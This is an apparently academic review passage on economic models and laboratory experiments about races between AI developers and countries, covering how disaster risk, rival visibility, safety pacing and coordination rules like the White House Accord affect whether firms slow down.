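If the rival deploys now, the expected loss from a disaster is the same in both rows (Tan's cancellation), so the developer should deploy too, however large $D$ is. If the rival tests, deploying now adds 20 percentage points of disaster risk, so testing is better if $D$ is more than 125.

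If the disaster's harm is set at 50, each developer does best by deploying now whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 200, both testing and both deploying now are stable outcomes, and both testing is much better for each developer. A developer should then test if it is at least 70 percent confident that its rival will. At 1,000, that threshold falls to 17 percent. So a worse disaster can slow the race by lowering how confident a developer must be that its rival will test.

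Tan expects a warning shot, a smaller accident that shows people the danger, to change little unless it leads to liability or prize-sharing, because the disaster cost cancels. In the example, though, an accident that raised both developers' estimates of $D$ from 50 to 200 would make joint testing possible. An accident could also backfire if each developer concluded that its rival was the reckless one.

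If the second system can also cause a disaster, the risk doesn't cancel out of a developer's choice even when its rival deploys now. The chance that at least one system fails is 51 percent with two untested systems in use, compared with 30 percent with one. Under this assumption, a developer does better to stay out when its rival rushes if $D$ is more than about 117. If $D$ is more than about 268, it should test its own system regardless of what the rival does.

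### Whether restraint can be stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that restraint can be stable when the danger is large enough. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one accelerates, the other still has a probability $x$, below one-half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss $c$, whichever comes first.

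Staying at the baseline is the best response to a rival that does the same if

$$c > (0.5 - x)(A - B) .$$

For example, suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and $x$ is 0.3. Accelerating against a patient rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16. Restraint is stable if the loss from the danger, $c$, is greater than 16. But if the rival accelerates, both countries suffer $c$ whatever the first country does, so its best response is to accelerate too.

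The two papers therefore agree about the case where a rival is certain to rush, but differ over whether a country can expect its rival to do anything else. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is already underway and the rival accelerates by default. That assumption is reasonable for a developer that knows its rival will deploy next week, but less convincing for two developers a year from finishing, since each could still decide to do more testing.

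The two models also differ in how small a cut in safety can win the race. In a preemption game, a player can go first by moving one day earlier, which adds almost no risk. In Abraham and colleagues' model, players can choose only between two paces, so getting ahead means taking on all the extra danger of the faster one.

Suppose both developers in the two-by-two example plan to test, and one considers stopping a day early, which would raise its own risk from 10 to 10.1 percent. If stopping early made it certain to be first, only a disaster cost of about 45,000 would deter it. If stopping early raised its chance of being first only from 50 to 51 percent, a cost of about 1,700 would deter it. Developers usually don't know each other's progress to the day, so the second case seems more realistic for most of the race. Near the end, if each could see that the other was about to deploy, Tan's result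 would be more plausible.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which the decisive system may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round and the baseline pace earns 1 more per round than acceleration, the loss from the danger in the earlier example needs to be only 7 for restraint to be stable. If acceleration instead earns 1 more per round, that loss must reach 25. The second case looks closer to the present AI industry, where better models bring in revenue before anyone has built artificial general intelligence.

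A developer that is well ahead may have reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare a country's choice to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, with the choice to pause and make its system safe. The country ahead can pause and still have a good chance of winning, and if it wins, its caution prevents a disaster. If it fears the disaster enough, it pauses while the other races. The two are most likely to race when they are nearly level, so a shrinking lead can remove this reason for restraint.

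*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable. Neither side would then want to be the first to break it. The post responds to Hunter Ash's argument that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent, because a country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had a working system under control.

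The post adds that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. That is true if pausing means nobody ever builds the system. If the race resumes after a pause for testing, the threshold does depend on how bad losing is. In the two-by-two example, if coming second to a safe system were worth minus 100 rather than zero, joint testing would require the harm from a disaster to exceed 350 instead of 125.

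Ash's argument is stronger against a rival that might build in secret. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma for much the same reason, because each side would prefer to cooperate if it could rely on the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need ways to check each other's compliance, since in every version of their model a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

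## Models in which AI rivals can watch each other and slow down

In the market-entry example, a firm enters once, and a rival that sees it enter can only enter later. AI developers choose their speed continually, so one can slow down or stop, and a rival that sees this may do the same. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1985 model, and Andrew Koh published two papers in 2026 on when this ability to watch and respond is enough to slow a race. Gan's paper, from November 2026, is about how much more a binding rule would achieve.

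### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is permanent, and the other firm sees it at once. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The risk of disaster at any moment depends only on the more advanced firm's technology.

Take a firm whose rival has already stopped. Another month of development would raise its profits permanently by some percentage, but might destroy them altogether. If the gain is 3 percent and the risk is 1 percent, the firm should continue. In general, it should continue as long as

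$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(t_i,t_j)}{\partial t_i} > \lambda(t_i),$$

where $\pi(t_i,t_j)$ is its yearly profit when its own technology has reached $t_i$ and its rival's has reached $t_j$, and $\lambda$ is the hazard rate. The left side is the proportional gain from advancing.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set two limits on how far the technology advances. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival were still at its starting level. The upper limit is where it would stop if its rival had just stopped at exactly the same level. In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm ends up between these limits.

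In one of their examples, better technology lowers the cost of making a product. Counting time in years, each firm's unit cost $c$ starts at 1 and falls at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, while the hazard is a constant 50 percent a year. Each firm's profit is proportional to $(5-2c_i+c_j)^2$, so its proportional gain from advancing is

$$\frac{4c_i}{5-2c_i+c_j}.$$

At the start this gain is 100 percent a year, twice the hazard of 50 percent, so both firms advance. If they stay level, the gain falls to 50 percent after 0.59 years, when the unit cost is 0.56. Against a rival that had not advanced, it would fall to 50 percent after 0.51 years. The technology therefore stops advancing between those two times, by which point the cumulative chance of disaster is between 23 and 25 percent.

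Both firms would be better off not starting. Half of each firm's expected gain comes at its rival's expense, and that half cancels out if both advance. The gain is then 50 percent a year at the start, the same as the hazard, and is lower than the hazard after that. At an interest rate of 10 percent, if both continue to the upper limit, each firm is worth about 8 percent less than if both had stopped immediately. But if both planned to stop immediately, either could do better by continuing alone for half a year.

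At the upper limit this temptation disappears. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, now the only one still going, will also want to stop. So the firm can stop without losing its position. The same argument works with more than two firms.

### When a stop takes time to notice

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the hazard is 100 percent a year. With no delay, both firms stop immediately, because the gain from a firm's own progress is only half the hazard.

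Each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both stop, and 1.18 times that profit if both race until disaster strikes. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing is worth only 0.74 times its current yearly profit, because its rival keeps taking its business and the danger continues.

Racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 years. Racing brings disaster within a year on average, so with a 15-year average delay the rival has about a 6 percent chance of noticing before a disaster. Mutual restraint is so valuable here that even this small chance of it justifies stopping.

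With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather let the other stop first. The technology may go past the upper limit during this waiting game. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the expected overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### Doubting that the rival would ever stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability $p$ and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two years in the same example, their formulas give three ranges of $p$.

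- If $p$ is below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- If $p$ is between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may all stop at once, but they may also all race, because neither is willing to stop first.
- If $p$ is above 17 percent, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this is limited. It is at most $(\bar\ell/\ell)^2$, where $\ell = p/(1-p)$ is the odds that a firm is rational and $\bar\ell$ is the odds at the 17 percent boundary. At $p = 50$ percent, the limit is about 4 percent.

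These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous. If the hazard were 60 percent a year instead of 100, firms would race in every equilibrium unless $p$ was above 38 percent. At the lower hazard, a firm gives up more by stopping alone, so it needs more confidence that its rival will follow.

Faster detection doesn't always help. It makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will respond sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms do that, neither stops. Suppose $p$ is about 8 percent in the original example. Both firms can agree to stop at once if the average delay is more than about 28 months. If the delay is between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is less than 7 months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo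 an understanding that had depended on neither firm being able to check on the other.

All of this assumes that the danger ends when development does. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped. Stopping then avoids only the further increase in the hazard, and a firm should stop when its proportional gain falls to

$$\frac{\lambda'(t)}{r+\lambda(t)}.$$

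Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and another year of development would permanently add 5 percentage points to the annual hazard. If the hazard is already 10 percent, the firm stops developing once its gain falls to 33 percent a year, but if it is already 30 percent, the firm continues until the gain falls to 14 percent. Firms that already face a high hazard therefore take more risks, because they have less of a future to lose.

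### Keeping pace with safety work

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time, so a firm that has paused can start again. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety work can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of a firm's full speed. There is a hazard whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, even if both firms have paused, and none otherwise. Firms race if they develop at full speed and pace if they move along with the threshold. The heads of several AI companies have publicly favored pacing.

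A firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$ a year. Its own progress raises profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$. Suppose the two firms start level on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant $\lambda$. If both pace forever, profits grow at rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without any danger. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate $\alpha-\beta$, but each firm may lose everything. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two plans are worth

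$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Joint pacing is better when

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If safety advances at half of full speed, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this means a hazard above 5 percent a year.

Neither firm chooses for both, so that comparison doesn't settle what they will do. A firm deciding whether to break away compares joint pacing with racing while its rival still paces. If the rival never reacted, breaking away would be worth $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha+g\beta)$, which is more than pacing is worth if the hazard is below $(1-g)\alpha$, or 15 percent in the example. The table uses an interest rate of 30 percent, but the 5 and 15 percent cutoffs don't depend on the rate.

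| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Race against a rival that never reacts | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 4.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 | Racing only |
| 10 percent | 4.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 20 percent | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 10 percent, a firm would gain by racing if its rival kept pacing regardless. But if the rival sees this and immediately starts racing too, the firm never gets ahead and ends up with 3.3 instead of 4.0. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium from 5 percent upwards, provided each firm sees the other's progress at once and responds.

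Racing is also an equilibrium up to 15 percent. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other still pushes past the threshold, so the first loses profit without making anyone safer. Tan's argument that the disaster cancels out of the decision applies here too. Above 15 percent, racing is no longer an equilibrium because a firm that is slightly ahead would gain by waiting at the threshold until its rival drew near, even if it expected the rival to keep racing.

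These three regions come from strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also show that when firms can respond to past behavior, they can sustain pacing under the same condition by threatening to race forever after any breach, provided the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an average hazard, defined as the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

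### Letting the lead close

Under pacing, the firm ahead holds at the threshold while the firm behind races to catch up, so it loses its whole lead. It accepts this because the two will then pace together. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example with a rising hazard in which the rival would instead race on after catching up. The firm ahead would then get 0.3396 times its initial yearly profit by waiting, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so it would do better to race.

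In this model, whether a shrinking lead is a reason to hurry depends on how the rival will behave once it catches up.

The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are level but already above the threshold, they could pause until safety caught up, but during the pause they would still be in danger and their profits would not grow. With the table's 10 percent hazard, both prefer to race forever once they are more than about nine months of full-speed progress above the threshold, a gap that safety work would take about 18 months to close.

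Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2 percent instead of 5, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 6 percent instead of 15. This is partly because a firm that races would then gain less over one that paces. A government that wanted companies to slow down voluntarily could therefore fund safety research that all of them could use.

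### Systems that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use new systems internally for some time before release. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag. In their model, a system earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm releases it.

The lag makes cheating more attractive. With a one-year lag, a firm can race for a year before its rival sees it. By then the firm is ahead by half a year of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too, because neither can go faster than full speed.

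With the numbers in the table, pacing can last at a 10 percent hazard only if the lag is at most 2.6 years. At 6 percent, the lag can be at most about five months. At 15 percent or more, pacing can last whatever the lag, because a firm does worse by racing even if its rival never reacts. But if there is any lag at all, both firms racing is also a possible outcome, however high the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the companies. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests AI systems, could report internal progress before release and so shorten the lag. Such reports would help most when the danger is moderate. In the example, the firms prefer to race if the hazard is below 5 percent, even when they can see everything.

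The assumption that an unreleased system is harmless and earns nothing is doubtful for AI, because using a system internally brings both benefits and risks. Cheating would therefore be more profitable and more dangerous than in the model, so a hidden lead might be either more or less tempting.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan tries to estimate how long a race would last and how much a shared limit would slow it. The model covers a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Racing labs spend 50 percent and finish the takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would spend 0.06 percent and take 69 months.

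That rule would almost end capability research. Progress continues because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so by month 69 they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. In practice, labs that had nearly stopped research might buy fewer chips, which would make the takeoff even longer. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the labs would devote 7.7 percent to capability research. The chance of catastrophe would then be 47 percent, compared with 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the full rule.

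To see why labs race, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the answer is just the discount rate $r$, which is 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab requires

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi .$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\pi$ is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value, and $\kappa$ measures how much finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs, a prize worth half the industry's value and $\kappa$ at 7.5 percent a month, the total is 8.25 percent, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

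The discount rate is multiplied by $N$ because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The other term comes from the contest for the prize, which is far from winner-take-all, since a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins only 55 percent of the time.

The extra risk comes partly from the contest and partly from the danger that labs ignore, and the size of each share depends on which of the two Gan removes first.

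| Share of the extra risk from racing | Contest | Ignored danger |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91 percent | 9 percent |
| Ignored danger removed first | 39 percent | 61 percent |
| Average of the two orders | 65 percent | 35 percent |
| Average if racing carries a 25 percent risk | 44 percent | 56 percent |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. So the 91 percent figure by itself overstates the contest's importance. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the ignored danger is the larger cause on average.

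### What the calibration assumes

The 18 months are an input to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The three labs, the 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 40 percent risk under a system of safety checks come from the same example. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to estimate how productive safety research is. Gan separately assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety, that the prize is half of the industry's value, and that half of the danger comes from using models and half from training stronger ones.

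Gan then sets $\kappa$ at whatever value makes labs choose the assumed 50 percent. The contest therefore accounts for all the speed that discounting and ignored danger can't explain. If labs race for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the contest's estimated effect will include the resulting speed.

If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of $\kappa$ would make labs settle at 50 percent. With $\kappa$ kept at its original value, they would spend the maximum, 95 percent. The direction of the main result is more secure than its size. Across the paper's variations that change one input at a time, the contest accounts for 69 to 96 percent of the extra risk when Gan removes it first.

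### One lab that slows down alone

Suppose one lab cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06 percent and the other two respond in their own interest. Those two also slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring. A promise by all three to adopt the rule would not last without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again.

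Gan finds that more labs usually raise the risk. Going from two labs to four or five shortens the takeoff from 28 months to 15 and raises the risk from 53 percent to 81 percent. In the market-entry example, by contrast, a third firm delayed the first entry. Gan's labs compete for a single prize, and each extra lab is another rival that could win it. For these figures, Gan holds the industry's total danger fixed as labs join. If each lab instead adds its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

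The other remedy Gan considers is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This goes further than the transparency Fudenberg and Koh recommend, because rivals would have to share their discoveries, not only their progress. A lab that published late or kept its best work private would restart the race, and foreign rivals could use whatever it did publish.

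### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Each company is to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord mentions possible future laws but sets no penalties. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called it only "a start".

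Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit the speed of development. This follows almost directly from the model, in which each lab gains exactly as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

The audits might still make development safer by pushing labs to do more safety work. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because the lower danger would give them less reason to go slowly. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

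The accord could matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where the problem may be that companies can't see each other's internal progress. An outside auditor could report this progress, but as Gan notes, the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a rival may learn nothing from them. Publishing a few facts about internal capabilities would be a much smaller step than agreeing on a speed limit, and it might be enough at moderate levels of danger.

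A common limit would also raise a problem under competition law. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and competition authorities may object to such meetings. An agreement among rivals to do less research would be harder to defend than an agreement on safety checks.

### Whether a rival follows or backs off

The three papers and the 1985 model differ in what firms can undo, what they see and what they compete for.

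| | Can a firm change its choice? | What can it respond to? | What does being ahead bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption model of 1985 | No, adoption is permanent | The rival's adoption, at once | More profit until the follower adopts |
| *Racing to Ruin* | No, stopping is permanent | The rival's stop, at once or after a random delay | More profit each year |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, at any time | The rival's progress, at once or after a fixed lag | More profit each year |
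| Gan | No, each lab keeps one research share | Nothing during the takeoff | Better odds of a single prize |

In the market-entry example, letting firms see each other brought the first entry forward from 6.40 years to 3.58. In Fudenberg and Koh's papers, letting AI developers see each other usually holds them back. The effects differ because rivals respond differently to what they see. A firm that finds the new market occupied stays out for years, which gives the leader a long time alone, whereas a developer that sees its rival start racing can race too, so the rival gains little by starting first.

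The 1985 model contains both cases. Its two established firms could wait together until year 14 because neither could have stayed ahead for long. Pacing at a moderate hazard works the same way. Both firms can wait or both can rush, and waiting is better for both, but waiting can become impossible if a rival is slow to respond.

Visibility would help less if the first developer to reach some capability could shut its rivals out, for instance by locking in customers or using the system to block competitors. A rival that saw another firm pull ahead could then no longer undo that lead by racing, and firms would again move earlier to preempt each other, as in the 1985 model. Fudenberg and Koh leave this possibility out, since in both papers a firm that is behind can keep developing and earning.

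Labs in Gan's contest speed up because of business stealing, since each month a lab gains takes some of the odds of winning from the others. This isn't preemption in the 1985 sense. The labs fix their research shares in advance, much as Reinganum's firms fixed their dates, so none of them speeds up to change what another will do later. If labs could watch each other and adjust, they might race harder near the end of the takeoff, or they might restrain each other as in Fudenberg and Koh's second paper.

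Being able to reverse a decision can also either prolong a race or shorten it. If firms in *Racing to Ruin* could restart after stopping, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the upper limit would no longer hold, because a firm might refuse to stop for fear that its rival would resume. But the same threat could persuade both firms to stop much earlier than either limit, since each would know that continuing would make the other resume.

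## Laboratory experiments on preemption and on simulated AI races

Once a company has rivals, nobody can observe when it would have acted without them. In a laboratory, the same people can make the same timing decision first alone and then against rivals. Economists and psychologists have run several such experiments, mostly with students, and in July 2026 two researchers published one framed as a race between technology companies.

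### A prize that only the first investor gets

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, tested whether rivals make people invest sooner. In each round, a student watched the value of an investment move on a screen. It started at 50 and went up or down by 3 percent five times a second, with rises slightly more likely than falls. The student could press the space bar to invest and earn the current value minus a private cost, which the computer drew at random between 50 and 80. The opportunity could also vanish at any moment, in which case the student earned nothing.

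The 72 students, undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then ten more alone. In the groups, only the first to invest earned anything, and nobody learned what the others had done until the round ended. The groups changed every round, which made 600 three-player markets. Half the students played short rounds, averaging 29 seconds, and half played long ones, averaging 67 seconds.

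Their 2008 working paper sets out what each investor should do. An investor who is alone and has a cost of 60 should wait until the value reaches 90 in the short rounds and 108 in the long ones, where the opportunity is less likely to vanish. With two rivals, an investor with cost $C$ should never hold out for more than

$$\frac{2C + 80}{3},$$

which is about 67 for a cost of 60. This is the cost one would expect the cheaper of the two rivals to have if both had costs above 60. The formula ignores the chance that the opportunity vanishes. That chance only adds to the hurry, so 67 is an upper limit in both kinds of round.

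Hurrying this much substantially reduces earnings. In the short rounds, an investor with a cost of 60 who invested at 67 would earn an average of 2.8 points a round, even if sure of being first, while one who waited for 90 would earn 5.1. In the long rounds, the averages are 3.5 and 8.5.

| | Short rounds | Long rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a cost of 60, alone | 90 | 108 |
| Prediction for a cost of 60, two rivals | at most 67 | at most 67 |
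| Observed median for all costs, alone | about 80 | about 87 |
| Observed median for all costs, two rivals | 66 to 67 | 66 to 67 |

The students invested much sooner when they had rivals, but they also invested too soon when alone. At the average cost of 65, a lone investor should have waited for a value of about 98 or 117. Comparing the students' choices in groups with the ideal choice for someone alone therefore overstates the effect of rivals.

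Longer rounds increased the reward for patience. They made lone investors wait for higher values, as they should have, but had no detectable effect on investors with rivals, who got nothing if they came second. If the same is true of AI companies, making extra testing more valuable might do little to delay a release in a winner-take-all race.

The theory also correctly predicted who would invest first. The investor with the lowest cost did so about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5 percent. When the investor with the middle cost invested first, the median difference between that cost and the lowest was only 2.5 points.

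Two other predictions matched the data less well. An investor with a low cost has an advantage and can hold out for a larger profit. In theory, this profit should fall by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost, but on average the students held out for about the same profit whatever their cost. However, investors with high costs had almost nothing to gain, and when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to investors with more at stake, the data fitted the prediction better.

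The theory also predicted stable behavior, but the students became more hurried over the 25 rounds with rivals. The profit they held out for fell from about 7 points to 4 in the short rounds, and from about 8 to 3 in the long ones. Being beaten seems to have been one cause. After losing to a rival, students lowered the profit they held out for by about 40 percent of what they could have made by investing at the winner's value. They made no clear change after winning with room to spare. This analysis explains only about 5 percent of the variation in their adjustments.

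In the long rounds, investors kept hurrying after their rivals had gone. Lone investors invested at an average value of 96 before the group rounds and 79 after them. Anderson and colleagues think the experience of competition carried over. There was no such change in the short rounds, so this is weak evidence that a company used to racing would keep hurrying when it no longer needed to.

### Not knowing when rivals will be ready

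In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the investors didn't know each other's costs. Brunnermeier and Morgan studied players who didn't know when their rivals would be ready to move. They ran 16 sessions with 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, who played in groups of six.

Each student owned an asset whose price rose by 2 percent every half second. At a random moment, its true value stopped growing, but the price kept rising. Each student received a message about this after a random delay of up to 45 seconds. The first three to sell got the current price, and the other three got the lower true value. A student who had received the message could gain by waiting, but risked letting three others sell first.

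In a second version, the messages arrived within 25 seconds. That makes it easier to guess when rivals will be ready and therefore to sell just before them, which should shorten everyone's wait. In a third version, the delay was again up to 45 seconds, but everyone could see each sale as it happened. The table converts the results to seconds.

| | Messages within 45 seconds | Messages within 25 seconds | Within 45 seconds, sales visible |
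|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the message, predicted | 11.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| First seller's wait after the message, observed | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Time between second and third sales, predicted | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Time between second and third sales, observed | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

The observed waits look short partly because each round ended before the most patient students had acted. After correcting for this, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimate an average planned wait of 8.6 seconds with the wide window and 5.5 with the narrow one. Students hurried more when their rivals' timing was easier to predict, but the difference was much smaller than the theory implied. The direction of this difference fits Hopenhayn and Squintani's conclusion that secrecy weakens undercutting between rivals who are ready to act.

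Whether sales were visible made no detectable difference to how long the first seller waited. But once somebody had sold, the others followed quickly if they could see it. The second sale came an average of 2 seconds after the first when sales were visible and 12 seconds after when they were hidden. In the market-entry example, by contrast, a firm that saw its rival enter waited for years. The students had reason to follow at once because two places were still open and would soon be gone. An early AI release could prompt others in the same way if several companies can still share the market and each expects the remaining places to fill up.

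Some students sold too early for reasons that had little to do with preemption. In more than 10 percent of rounds with the wide window, three students had sold before the true value stopped growing. Students were more likely to sell without a message the longer a round went on without one, although the elapsed time should not have mattered. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some students locked in a gain once the price was high enough. A few sales were accidents, because students sold by moving the mouse over a box.

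### Deciding on less evidence

Psychologists have studied a choice much like an AI developer's, in which people can gather more evidence but may lose the reward to someone who decides sooner.

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) had students at Arizona State University guess whether a grid of 25 hidden tiles was mostly yellow or mostly blue. The students could uncover one tile a second and guess whenever they liked. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one. For example, a student who had uncovered seven tiles and found six yellow had an 88 percent chance of being right if they guessed yellow.

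Some students played alone, while others played against the recorded choices of an earlier student and scored nothing on a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly. Competition made students uncover fewer tiles before guessing and guess correctly less often. Tiokhin and Derex had planned for at most 260 participants and set a minimum effect size in advance. To confirm the hypothesis, the entire 95 percent interval for the reduction in tiles uncovered had to be above 1.22 tiles. For accuracy, the smallest effect that counted was equivalent to a fall from 80 percent correct to about 77 percent.

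Competition might also have made people work faster, which would have let them gather as much evidence in less time. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex had some students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no evidence that students solved the problems faster when they had a rival, though the result was inconclusive.

The rival in this game was a recording of someone who had played alone, so its timing didn't change in response to the player. Two live players who each tried to guess just before the other might have hurried more.

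Waiting can be better if the rival is careless. Suppose the rival guesses correctly with probability $p$. A player who guesses just before the rival, on the same amount of evidence, gains $2p - 1$ points on average. A player who lets the rival guess and then uncovers every tile is certain to be right, but scores only if the rival was wrong, which happens with probability $1 - p$. So waiting is better if $p$ is below two-thirds. An AI developer could gain from a reckless rival's failure in the same way, though not in Tan's model, where that failure is a disaster for both.

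People cut their search even more sharply in a game from *Rivals in the dark*, by Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues. Two players draw sample results from two gambles to find out which is worth more. The first to stop chooses a gamble, and the other player gets the one left. Phillips (2014), in *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, reports that the median number of draws was 18 for people playing alone and 1 for people with a rival.

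Deciding almost at once is sensible in this game. A player who knew how long the rival would search would do best to stop one draw before the rival. Without knowing this, stopping much too early reduces earnings less than stopping one draw too late. Players who chose first earned less than people playing alone but more than those who had to take what was left.

These players chose far earlier than a person would alone. But the two always received both gambles between them, so choosing early did not reduce their combined earnings. In the investment experiment, investing early reduced the group's earnings, because the winner gave up profit that nobody else received. An AI race would be more like the investment experiment, because an unsafe release destroys value instead of only deciding who gets it.

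### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

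The company that had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent that was fixed for each pair. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

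A race lasts nine rounds on average. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of that length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points |
| 60 percent | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points |
| 90 percent | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points |

When the maximum risk is high, two players who always choose Unsafe do very badly. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds little risk, so the temptation is much the same as in a preemption game.

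Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. With a 90 percent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe that often would have had about an even chance of losing everything.

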